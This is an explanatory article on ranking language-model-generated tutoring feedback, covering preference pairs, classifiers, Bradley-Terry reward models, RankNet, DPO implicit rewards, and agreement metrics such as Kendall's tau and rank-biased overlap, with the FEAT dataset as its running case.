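# Ranking generated feedback with binary and pairwise preference models, and testing the rankers against reference orders

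## What does it mean to rank generated feedback?

Feedback on a student's work is a comment that points out what is right or wrong in it and how the student might continue. A large language model (a program that generates text) can write several different comments on the same piece of work. Ranking generated feedback means ordering these comments, called *candidates*, from best to worst. A *ranker* is a trained model that orders the candidates, either by scoring each one or by comparing them two at a time.

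Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of techniques that use judgements of a language model's answers to train it further. In RLHF, "feedback" means a labeller's judgement of a text, whereas in teaching it means the comment itself, which is what is being judged here.

### Why generate several candidates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and usually draws at random from the likelier ones, so the same request can produce a different draft each time, and some drafts will be better than others. If each draft has an even chance of being good and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of five is good is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. But a teacher who picks one of the five at random still has only an even chance of getting a good one, so generating more drafts helps only if there is a way to pick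 out the good ones. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because a model that misreads a student's answer once will probably misread it again. Using drafts from several different models reduces that problem somewhat.

The approach assumes that judging is easier than writing. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data, since both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

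The simplest way to use a ranker is *best-of-N selection*. For an input x, the system generates N candidates y₁, …, y_N, the ranker gives each a score r(x, yᵢ), and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert distinguishes this from rejection sampling, which generates and scores candidates in the same way but then trains the model further on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and has to generate N candidates for every request.

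The most obvious use for a ranker is choosing the best available comment to show a student. *AICoFe Demo* (Becerra, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for giving feedback on oral presentations in university courses. Three language models each draft a comment on the same presentation, covering strengths, weaknesses and a plan of action, and the teacher selects, edits or combines sentences from the drafts. This means reading three drafts for every student. A ranker could put the most promising draft first, or select one without the teacher.

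Selected feedback can also be used to train models. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) had GPT-5.1 write eight candidate comments on each trait of each student essay, such as its organisation or word choice. Three trained evaluators scored the candidates for specificity, helpfulness and validity. The researchers rescaled each evaluator's scores to sum to one across the eight candidates, averaged the three results for each candidate and kept the candidate with the highest average. They used the selected comments as examples to train smaller models to grade essays and write feedback. They also gave the comments to small models, standing in for students, as advice on revising an essay.

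A ranking can determine which system to use. Before the field experiment in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants ranked drafts from four models alongside a fifth option, writing the feedback from scratch, and the researchers deployed the model with the most first-place rankings. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), five grading models graded the feedback from each of 40 combinations of model and workflow, and the researchers measured the accuracy of those grades against grades that humans had reconciled. They gave each combination its score under its worst-performing grader, reasoning that good feedback has to work even when a student who struggles with the material misunderstands it.

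The same ranking error has different effects in these settings. In a comparison of systems over thousands of items, random errors largely cancel out, although a consistent bias, such as one toward long replies, would not. When a ranker chooses between two comments for one student, an error leaves that student with the worse comment, and no averaging makes up for it. In training, the next model learns the ranker's biases, which may then be hard to spot.

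### Preference pairs and their labels

Rankers usually learn from *preference pairs*, each made up of two candidates for the same input and a label that marks one as better (*chosen*) and the other as worse (*rejected*). The label is relative, and Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a pair when both answers are correct or both are wrong. Annotators could instead score each candidate out of five, and some datasets start from such scores, but developers commonly train on relative orderings. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one text, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers then reduce the answer to a single bit for training, which loses the strength of the preference.

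Human labels can come from ordinary work. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech built a grading tool for a university probability course that shows a teaching assistant two drafts of feedback for each student answer. An assistant who uses one draft unchanged creates one preference pair. An assistant who edits a draft or writes something new creates two pairs, in which the assistant's text is preferred to each of the original drafts. Those two pairs don't show which draft was better.

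A *synthetic preference* is a label that a model or a rule supplies in place of a human judgement of that pair. Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, used both models and rules to label comments on wrong answers to school mathematics questions. For each wrong answer, they took one comment by a teacher and three by language models, had GPT-4 score all four, and formed up to six pairs, dropping any pair with equal scores. They also applied a rule that a comment written for a given wrong answer is better for that answer than a comment written for a different one. The rule is plausible because the comments look alike, often containing the same numbers, but only one of them fits the mistake.

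Much of the appeal of synthetic labels is their low cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's label costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but high in bias. The difference matters for a ranker because noise averages out as the data grow, but a ranker can learn a consistent bias.

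Testing a ranker also requires a *reference order*, an ordering of the candidates, usually by annotators, that the tester treats as correct. The ranker orders the candidates without access to the reference order, and the tester measures how far the two orders agree.

### The running case: five replies to each item

*FEAT* (Seo et al., 2025) presents a dataset of preference-labelled feedback for tutoring in English. Human annotators ranked the feedback in one part, DIRECT-Manual, while another part has synthetic preferences. Every item in DIRECT-Manual has five candidates, one each from a human, two systems built on GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019), and OpenAI's later and much stronger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

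Annotators ranked the five replies by whether they were correct and whether they avoided revealing the answer to the student. Correctness came first, so a correct reply that revealed the answer still ranked above an incorrect one that didn't.

An invented example shows how such a rule works. A student reads that a library closes at eight from Monday to Thursday and at five on Friday. Asked when it closes on Friday, the student answers "eight".

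| Reply | Correct? | Reveals the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Eight is the closing time from Monday to Thursday. Which sentence mentions Friday?" | Yes | No |
| B. "Not quite. Try reading the passage again." | Yes | No |
| C. "Not quite. On Friday it closes at five." | Yes | Yes |
| D. "Well done, that's right!" | No | No |
| E. "No, it closes at six." | No | No |

A and B belong at the top, C in the middle, and D and E at the bottom. The two criteria cannot separate A from B, although A is plainly the more useful hint, nor can they separate D from E. Ties are unavoidable if each criterion is a yes-or-no question, because two such questions allow only four combinations of answers for five replies. Completing the order therefore requires something beyond the stated rule.

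Suppose the annotators agree on the order A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. Every two replies form one preference pair, which gives 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. A is the chosen reply in four of them, B in three, C in two and D in one. D is chosen over E even though it congratulates a student on a wrong answer, because "chosen" means only "better than the alternative".

Once the list is cut into pairs, A over E, a useful hint over a false statement, becomes one pair, and so does A over B, a much closer call, because the list doesn't record how much better one reply is than another. The ten labels are also always consistent with one another, since they come from a single list. An annotator who judged the ten pairs separately could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ordering would fit those answers. Ten separate yes-or-no judgements have 1,024 possible combinations, of which only 120 correspond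 to an order of five replies.

### What makes feedback hard to order

A comment on a student's mistake has many good versions, which may share hardly any words, so a program can't check it against a single answer as it can with a sum. For this reason, Scarlatos and colleagues warn against scoring a comment by its overlap with an expert's, because overlap can reward irrelevant features and miss the important ones. Chu and colleagues describe the criteria for good feedback as open-ended and dependent on context, which is why labelling it well takes expert judgement and is so expensive.

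The criteria also conflict with each other. Stating the right answer is often the easiest way to be accurate, but it can do the student's work for them. "Try reading the passage again" says nothing inaccurate and doesn't reveal the answer, but it helps very little. How to balance the criteria is a decision about teaching, and researchers have made it differently. Scarlatos and colleagues ask five yes-or-no questions: whether a comment is correct, keeps the answer back, suggests a next step, diagnoses the error and encourages the student. An incorrect comment scores zero, and a correct one scores the share of the five criteria that it meets.

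A correct comment that reveals the answer but also suggests, diagnoses and encourages scores 4/5, or 0.8, while a correct comment that withholds the answer and does nothing else scores 0.4. The rule for DIRECT-Manual reverses this order, because it ranks a correct comment that withholds the answer above a correct one that reveals it. Both schemes put correctness first, but they lead to different choices about which of these two comments a student should see. Chu and colleagues drop the criterion about revealing answers, since an essay has no single correct answer to give away.

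How feedback should be ranked also depends on who reads it. In *Feedback That Clicks* (2025), physics students used three prompts to generate three versions of feedback and ranked the results. The version from the most elaborate prompt, which combined prompting techniques with principles of effective feedback, came first for 61.7% of the students and last for 30.1%, with very few placing it in the middle. Some of that split may reflect differences in the texts, because the students chose their own AI models and so did not all rank the same three comments. Even so, a single order for everyone would probably have suited a sizeable minority badly. Teachers differ too. Woodrow and colleagues treat fit with a course's terminology, grading rigour and style of explanation as part of quality, so the same comment could deserve a higher place in one course than in another.

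A ranker for material like this can learn to answer a yes-or-no question about one candidate or about a pair, or it can learn to score each candidate so that chosen texts score above rejected ones. Another option is to train a text-writing model directly on the pairs and compute a score from the probabilities it assigns to each candidate. All of these methods can learn from the same ten pairs, but the pairs alone don't determine which method ranks best.

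A ranker that closely reproduces the annotators' order may have learned to judge the quality of the feedback. It may instead have learned some other regularity in the five replies that correlates with the annotators' judgements, such as which of the five sources wrote each one. The ranking helps a student only if the top reply is in fact better to receive than the others.

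## How do the different rankers turn preferences into an order?

A ranker starts as a language model, and training adjusts it to reduce a *loss*, a number that gets smaller as the model's output agrees more closely with the preference labels. For FEAT, Seo and colleagues trained four kinds of ranker: a binary classifier, a reward model, RankNet (a ranking method from 2005) and a language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). The classifier in FEAT compares two candidates at a time. Elsewhere, "binary classifier" often means a model that assesses one candidate on its own, which uses different labels and ranks differently.

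| Ranker | Takes as input | Produces | Orders candidates by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair classifier | Two candidates together | Probability that the first is better | Combining its verdicts on many pairs |
| Single-item classifier | One candidate | Probability that it is good, or that it won its comparison | Sorting by that probability |
| Scalar reward model | One candidate | A score | Sorting by score |
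| RankNet | One candidate | A score | Sorting by score |
| DPO-trained model | One candidate | Probability of the text, under the trained model and under an earlier copy | Sorting by the ratio of the two |

Every ranker also receives the material that the candidates respond to, such as the reading passage and the student's answer.

All the losses use the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z, called the *logit*, into a probability. The probability is 0.5 at z = 0, and it approaches 1 as z grows and 0 as z falls. Flipping the sign of z turns a 70% chance into a 30% chance, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Logarithms here are natural.

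### Two models called binary classifiers

A *pair classifier*, the kind in FEAT, takes both candidates in one text and produces a single logit, f(A, B). The predicted probability that the first candidate is better is σ(f(A, B)). With a label t that is 1 when the first candidate is better and 0 when the second is, the loss is *binary cross-entropy*:

−[t log σ(f(A, B)) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(f(A, B)))]

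One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

Seo and colleagues label a pair 1 when the chosen reply comes first and 0 when the rejected reply does. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes how Meta trains chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the better reply in a random position. If the chosen reply always came first, a classifier could bring its loss close to zero by answering "first" every time.

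A pair classifier processes both texts at once, so it can detect exactly where they differ, but it doesn't score candidates individually. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each reply, which Nie and colleagues get from a scalar reward model. They use their pair classifier only for evaluation, to estimate how often a new version of the chat model gives a better reply than the old one.

A *single-item classifier* takes one candidate and produces one logit. It uses the same cross-entropy loss, but the label describes that candidate alone, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Such labels don't require a second candidate, so developers can collect them from ordinary use. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, or would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They treat these predictions as secondary to annotators' preferences, because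 user behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The *outcome reward models* that Lambert describes are also single-item classifiers. They predict whether a solution is correct, usually with a separate prediction at every token (a word or part of a word), which developers then have to combine into one score, for instance by taking the average or minimum.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, showed how to train a single-item classifier on preference pairs. They label the chosen text in each pair "won" and the rejected text "lost", and train the classifier on each text separately. The classifier's logit serves as the text's score.

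In the library example, reply B is chosen in three of its four pairs, so a classifier that fitted the labels exactly would give it a probability of 0.75 (logit 1.10). C would get 0.5 (logit 0) and D 0.25 (logit −1.10). The logits for A, which always wins, and E, which always loses, would tend to plus and minus infinity. Sorting by logit recovers the original order. Sun and colleagues interpret the score as the chance of winning against a randomly drawn opponent, whereas a pair classifier estimates the chance of winning against one particular opponent.

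A score of this kind depends on which other replies a reply was compared with. If B were compared only once, with A, its only label would be "lost", the same as E's. A mediocre reply compared only with poor ones would mostly win. Comparing every reply with every other reply to the same item, as in FEAT's pairs, removes the problem within an item, but not between items.

Sun and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that choosing the best text requires only the right order, so any scores that rise whenever true quality rises will work, even if the gaps between them don't measure differences in quality. They also show that accuracy on single texts limits the errors in ordering. If the classifier gives the chosen text a positive logit and the rejected text a negative one, the pair is in the right order, so every wrongly ordered pair contains at least one wrongly classified text.

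### Scalar reward models and RankNet

A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the last token into one number. The model scores the two candidates of a pair separately, and only the loss brings them together. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A is preferable to B is σ(s_A − s_B), where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Writing s⁺ for the score of the chosen candidate and s⁻ for that of the rejected one, the loss is

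−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Suppose a reward model gives reply A, the hint about which sentence mentions Friday, a score of 1.2, and gives reply C, which states the closing time, a score of 0.4. The scores differ by 0.8, so the predicted probability that A is better is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Training then raises A's score and lowers C's by amounts proportional to 0.31, the probability the model still assigns to C being better. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17 and the changes would be proportional to 0.69. Pairs in the wrong order therefore influence training more than correctly ordered pairs.

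Adding 2 to both scores gives 3.2 and 2.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The single-item loss does change. If 1.2 and 0.4 were the logits of a single-item classifier, with A labelled "won" and C "lost", the two losses would add up to 1.18 before the shift and 2.53 after it, mostly because a logit of 2.4 gives C a 92% chance of having won.

A reward model's scores have no natural zero. A reply that scores 3.2 is better than one that scores 2.4, but both may be bad. A tutoring system that should say nothing when all five drafts are bad therefore can't identify that case from the scores without further calibration. A single-item classifier has a meaningful zero, the point at which "good" and "bad" are equally likely. With won-or-lost labels, however, zero means only that a reply wins half its comparisons, which a bad reply can do if the replies it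 is compared with are also bad.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the loss keeps falling after the order is right, from 0.37 at a gap of 0.8 to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score generated images with a Bradley-Terry objective, and found that the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of the others kept falling, towards the two ends of the scale. They switched to an objective that stops rewarding a wider gap past a set margin. Widening a correct gap doesn't change the order of that pair, so the effect matters less for ranking than for measuring how much better one text is.

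Another variant uses a margin to account for how much better one item in a pair is, which pairwise preferences normally leave out. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference, giving the loss −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻ − m), with a larger m when annotators saw a larger difference in quality. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished.

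Seo and colleagues describe RankNet as learning score differences with a binary cross-entropy loss. Written out for candidates A and B, that loss is

−[t log σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(s_A − s_B))]

When A is the chosen reply, t is 1 and the loss is −log σ(s_A − s_B), which is the Bradley-Terry loss. When B is chosen, t is 0 and the loss is −log(1 − σ(s_A − s_B)). Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), this equals −log σ(s_B − s_A), again the Bradley-Terry loss. RankNet and the scalar reward model therefore minimise the same function of the same score difference. In FEAT they also share a prompt format, so any gap between their results must come from something else, such as implementation details or chance differences between training runs.

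The cross-entropy form of the loss makes it easier to see that t can also be 0.5, for a tie. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels to teach a reward model that a difference in length or style alone shouldn't change the score. It attaches two answers to a question that neither of them addresses and labels the pair a tie. A tie would also suit replies A and B in the library example, which FEAT's two criteria can't separate, but a dataset of chosen and rejected texts can't record one.

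The ten pairs from one item are made from only five texts, so each text appears in four pairs. Lambert describes the same problem in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, for which labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Scattering the pairs through the training data made the reward model overfit, meaning it adapted too closely to the training examples. OpenAI instead put all the pairs for a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses, which also stopped prompts with many answers from dominating training.

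A ranker can also train on the whole list at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of five candidates as a series of choices, first the best of the five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. At each step, a candidate's chance of being chosen next is proportional to eˢ, where s is its score. With two candidates, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Seo and colleagues leave such listwise training to future work.

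### DPO and the implicit reward

DPO adds no scoring layer. The model remains a text generator, and its scores come from the probabilities it assigns to texts. The derivation, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a common objective in RLHF. The aim is to find a model π that earns a high average reward r(x, y) for its texts y on inputs x, minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* π₀. The reference model is usually a copy of the language model from before this stage of training, and a constant β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

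π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, it takes the reference model's probability for each text and scales it up when the reward is high. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every text the model could write, which is out of the question. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

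and the awkward term depends only on the input, not on the candidate. It cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two candidates for the same input. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with y⁺ for the chosen text and y⁻ for the rejected one, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by the text's *implicit reward*, β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which measures how much more likely the text has become since training began.

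With β = 0.1, a chosen reply with a log-probability of −62 under the trained model and −65 under the reference model has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The rejected reply has a log-probability of −50 under the trained model and −49 under the reference model, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. The difference of 0.4 gives the chosen reply a 60% chance of being better, with a loss of 0.51. The implicit reward ranks the chosen reply first even though the trained model is about 160,000 times more likely to write the rejected one (e⁻⁵⁰ / e⁻⁶² = e¹²).

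Ranking by raw probability would reverse this pair, and it also favors short texts in general. A text's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one for each token, so longer texts tend to score lower whatever their quality. In DIRECT-Manual, the human-ranked part of FEAT, replies from one of the GPT-2 systems average 37 tokens and human replies average 14. If the average log-probability per token were −2, a figure invented for illustration, replies of those lengths would score −74 and −28. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of this effect, since both log-probabilities are sums over the same tokens. A variant called SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token instead.

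A DPO-trained ranker can use any of several ranking rules, which won't always produce the same order. Seo and colleagues say only that theirs uses log-probability differences between chosen and rejected replies, so it is unclear whether they used the reference model when ranking. That choice could affect how well DPO appears to rank, regardless of whether implicit rewards carry over to new texts as well as explicit ones do.

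DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two texts' implicit rewards, so it can fall without the chosen text becoming more likely. Lambert notes that training can reduce the probability of both texts, and the rejected one's by more, so a negative implicit reward doesn't mean that a reply is bad. Z(x) cancels only when both candidates answer the same input, so implicit rewards can order five replies to one student but can't compare replies to different students. Sun and colleagues argue that scalar reward models and single-item classifiers can learn from comparisons between answers to different prompts, which DPO's derivation doesn't cover.

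### Verdicts that don't fit any order

A set of pairwise verdicts must be antisymmetric and transitive to form an order. *Antisymmetry* means that swapping the candidates reverses the verdict, so if A is better than B with probability 0.7, B is better than A with probability 0.3. *Transitivity* means that if A ranks above B, and B above C, then A ranks above C.

Any ranker that gives each candidate one number is antisymmetric and transitive. The difference s_A − s_B changes sign when A and B trade places, and if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Reward models, RankNet and implicit rewards all work this way, as do single-item classifiers if candidates are sorted by the logit. A classifier's yes-or-no answers alone aren't antisymmetric, because it can call both candidates good.

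A pair classifier guarantees neither property. "A then B" and "B then A" are different inputs, and nothing forces the model's outputs for them to agree. Suppose it gives the first reply a 65% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 55% chance when B comes first. It picks the first reply both times. The probability that A is better is then 0.65 in one order and 0.45 in the other, which averages to 0.55, so the model slightly favors A but more strongly favors whichever reply comes first.

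Averaging over both orders removes the effect of position but requires running the classifier twice for each pair. Presenting each pair once in a random order takes half as many runs. This prevents a bias towards first place from favouring the same candidate every time, but in the example the result depends on chance, because the reply that comes first wins. Position can also distort a test. If the tester always put the chosen reply first, a classifier with a bias towards first place would look more accurate than it is.

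Cycles can arise even without any effect of position. Imagine three replies that each do best on a different criterion:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a useful hint | A | B | C |
| Diagnoses the error | B | C | A |
| Encourages the student | C | A | B |

A judge who prefers whichever reply does better on two of three criteria can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle.

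Majority votes among rankers can also form a cycle. If three reward models ordered the replies as the three rows do, each would be consistent, but their majority preferences would form the same cycle. The fifth ranker in FEAT is an ensemble that takes a majority vote among the other four. Its pairwise votes can be intransitive even though three of its members are transitive, and they can also tie two to two.

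Whether a cycle counts as a mistake depends on what the ranker is supposed to reproduce. If teachers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a model that gives each candidate one score can't represent their preferences. Sun and colleagues mention this objection to the Bradley-Terry model. FEAT's reference order, however, is a list, so at least one verdict in any cycle must contradict it. Guaranteed transitivity therefore helps a ranker reproduce that order.

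Cycles can be common even when the pair classifier is usually right. If it were right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, any three candidates would form a cycle with probability 0.09. Five candidates contain ten groups of three, so an item with five candidates would have 0.9 such cycles on average. Real errors probably fall more often on close pairs, which should make cycles less common, because a single error between two neighbours in the true order swaps them without creating a cycle.

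### From pairwise verdicts to a list

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to compare every pair and count wins. Consistent verdicts give every candidate a different number of wins, and any inconsistency produces a tie somewhere. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D and E, they have three wins each, so the count can't determine which one to show the student. Adding up the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts will usually break the tie, since a win at 0.95 counts for more than a win at 0.55.

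Another option is to fit Bradley-Terry scores to the existing verdicts, which means finding the scores, one per candidate, that best explain them. This requires no further training of a language model. All the scores start at zero, so each candidate is expected to win half of its comparisons. The program then raises the score of each candidate that won more often than expected, lowers the others, recalculates the expectations and repeats until the scores settle. An undefeated candidate's score would rise forever, so in practice the fit includes a small penalty on large scores.

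Two recent systems work this way, but their judges are prompted language models rather than trained classifiers. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks a coding model's attempts at the same programming task. The judge also labels each preference as slight, clear or strong, and the fit gives stronger preferences more weight. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) ranks solutions to hard problems, mostly in competitive programming, and counts a tie as half a win for each side.

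If every pair has been compared once and all verdicts count equally, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores put the candidates in the same order as their win counts. The fit becomes useful when some pairs haven't been compared. Suppose two replies have each won one comparison and lost one, but one was compared with the two strongest candidates and the other with the two weakest. Their win rates are equal, but the fit ranks the reply with the stronger opponents higher. Zhou and colleagues prefer the fit to raw win rates for this reason.

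Skipping pairs is attractive because N candidates make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows with the square of N. If only the best candidate matters, a *winner-stays* scan needs just N − 1 comparisons. The program compares two candidates, then compares the winner with the next candidate, and continues to the end of the list. The scan gives no order below the top, and one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. With five candidates and 90% accuracy per comparison, again assuming independent errors, the best candidate survives with probability 0.9 if it enters last but only 0.66 if it enters first and must win four times. In a three-way cycle, whichever candidate enters last always wins.

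A complete order takes more comparisons. Five candidates have 120 possible orders, and six yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish at most 64 of them, so even a perfect judge sometimes needs at least seven comparisons. For large N, the minimum grows roughly as N log N. Sun and colleagues cite the same rate as a lower bound for estimating N scores from random comparisons.

*Swiss-style* schedules, which come from chess tournaments, focus comparisons where the order is still unclear. In each round, the program pairs candidates with similar numbers of wins and avoids rematches where it can. Wu and colleagues compare all pairs when there are fewer than five candidates and use Swiss rounds for five or more. Their schedule takes 8 comparisons instead of 10 for five candidates and 20 instead of 28 for eight, but saves none for six. Zhou and colleagues give each of 20 candidates four random opponents,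 which takes 40 comparisons instead of 190.

| Method | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per candidate | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Implicit reward (trained and reference model) | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| All pairs, one presentation order | 10 | 190 | 4,950 |
| All pairs, both presentation orders | 20 | 380 | 9,900 |
| Winner stays (finds the top candidate only) | 4 | 19 | 99 |
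| Swiss rounds by Wu and colleagues' formula | 8 | 70 | 450 |
| Four random opponents each | 10 | 40 | 200 |

The numbers are model runs per item. In FEAT, a run on a pair isn't much longer than a run on a single reply, because the passages average 193 words and the replies average between 9 and 29. Waiting time also depends on which runs can happen at the same time. With enough hardware, a system can score all candidates, or compare all pairs, at once. Swiss rounds have to run one after another, and so do the comparisons in a winner-stays scan.

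With five candidates, then, skipping pairs saves few comparisons. It saves more with larger sets, but a sparse schedule has trouble separating candidates of similar quality. On the 64 hardest problems that Zhou and colleagues tested, the top-ranked solution was correct in 42% of cases after two rounds of rewriting with four opponents per solution, and in 50% after a third round with ten opponents per solution. They credit the denser comparisons with the gain, although the extra rewriting may account for part of it.

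Seo and colleagues ran their rankers on all ten pairs of the five candidates and combined the results into a ranking, but they don't state the rule they used. The rule hardly matters for the reward model and RankNet, because win counts over all the pairs give the same order as the scores. For the pair classifier and the ensemble, a cycle can leave several replies tied, and a tie-break then has to order them. If the program kept tied replies in dataset order, it could favour the same source every time, and the measured agreement with the annotators would partly reflect the layout of the data.

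## What does a score for agreement with a reference order mean?

Seo and colleagues test their rankers on 475 items. Each ranker orders the five replies to an item, and rank-biased overlap (RBO) scores how closely that order matches the annotators' order. RBO is one of several common formulas for this, and the same order can look nearly perfect under one formula and mediocre under another.

In the examples below, the annotators' order is always ABCDE, from best to worst, and a string such as BACDE is a ranker's order of the same five candidates. The example scores are calculated from the definitions and are not results from FEAT.

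### Counting pairs and comparing places

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of candidate pairs that the ranker puts in the same order as the reference. Five candidates form ten pairs. If the reference order is ABCDE, a ranker that returns BACDE gets only the pair A and B wrong, so its accuracy is 0.9. A ranker that guesses gets half the pairs right on average.

*Kendall's tau* uses the same counts on a different scale. With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order,

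τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

where n is the number of candidates and the denominator is the number of pairs. For BACDE, tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. When neither order has ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information, but its zero point is the chance level.

*Spearman's correlation*, or rho, compares places instead of pairs. If dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's places in the two orders, and there are no ties,

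ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's rho squares each candidate's displacement, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones with the same total. If the reference order is ABCDE, BADCE and BCADE each have two pairs in the wrong order and a tau of 0.6. In BADCE, four candidates are one place off, and rho is 0.8. In BCADE, A is two places off and B and C are each one place off, and rho is 0.7.

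*Top-choice accuracy* is the share of items for which the ranker and the reference put the same candidate first. It is the natural measure for best-of-N selection, where a student sees only the first reply. However, it treats choosing the second-best reply as being as wrong as choosing the worst. With five candidates, random guessing gets 20%.

Tau and rho give the same penalty for swapping the best two candidates as for swapping the worst two. In a tutoring system that shows one reply, only the first swap changes what the student reads.

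### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced RBO in 2010 to give the top of a list more weight. They explain it using a reader who compares two lists from the top down, in a passage reproduced in a software package's documentation on Docs.rs. At each depth, the reader checks how much the lists overlap so far, then continues to the next depth with a fixed probability p or stops. RBO is the average overlap the reader can expect to see.

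Let A_d be the share of candidates that the two lists have in common in their first d places. RBO is then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A small p puts most of the weight on the first few places, and a large p spreads it further down the ranking. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024), values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for p correspond to readers who compare 5, 10 and 20 results on average.

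The sum is infinite because Webber and colleagues designed RBO for lists such as search results, of which a tester sees only the first part. The usual scoring method assumes that the agreement at the last visible depth continues forever. This works badly for five replies, because two orders of the same five candidates always agree fully at depth 5. With p = 0.9, depths 5 and beyond carry 66% of the weight, so a ranker that completely reversed the annotators' order would still score 0.74. With p = 0.99, the default in PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, a module for comparing search results, the same reversal would score 0.97.

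*Average overlap* avoids the problem by stopping at the end of the list and giving every depth the same weight:

AO = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n

Average overlap still gives more weight to the top of the list, because a candidate in the right place at the top counts towards the overlap at every later depth. BACDE swaps the first two candidates in the reference order, so its overlap is 0 at depth 1 and 1 from then on, and the average is 4/5, or 0.80. ABCED swaps the last two, so its overlap is below 1 only at depth 4, where three of the four candidates match, and the average is 0.95. Tau is 0.8 for both.

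| Ranker's order | Pairwise accuracy | Tau | Rho | Top choice right? | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.00 |
| ABCED | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.95 |
| BACDE | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No | 0.80 |
| ABEDC | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.88 |
| CBADE | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | No | 0.70 |
| AEDCB | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Yes | 0.72 |
| CDEAB | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | No | 0.42 |
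| EDCBA | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | No | 0.42 |
| Random order, on average | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20% of the time | 0.60 |

AEDCB puts the best reply first and reverses the rest. It has a higher average overlap than CBADE, although it gets six pairs wrong instead of three. It is the better ranking for showing one reply to a student, but much worse for producing preference pairs to train another model.

### Which version FEAT uses

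Seo and colleagues call their measure RBO but don't give a value for p. The first of their two worked examples, an item about tuition, makes it possible to work out which version they used. The ranker matches the annotators in the first two places and reverses the last three, giving ABEDC where the annotators have ABCDE. The agreement at the five depths is 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 1, which averages 0.8833, exactly the score they report. (An appendix gives 0.8333, apparently a misprint.) The infinite sum with any p below 1 would have given at least 0.92.

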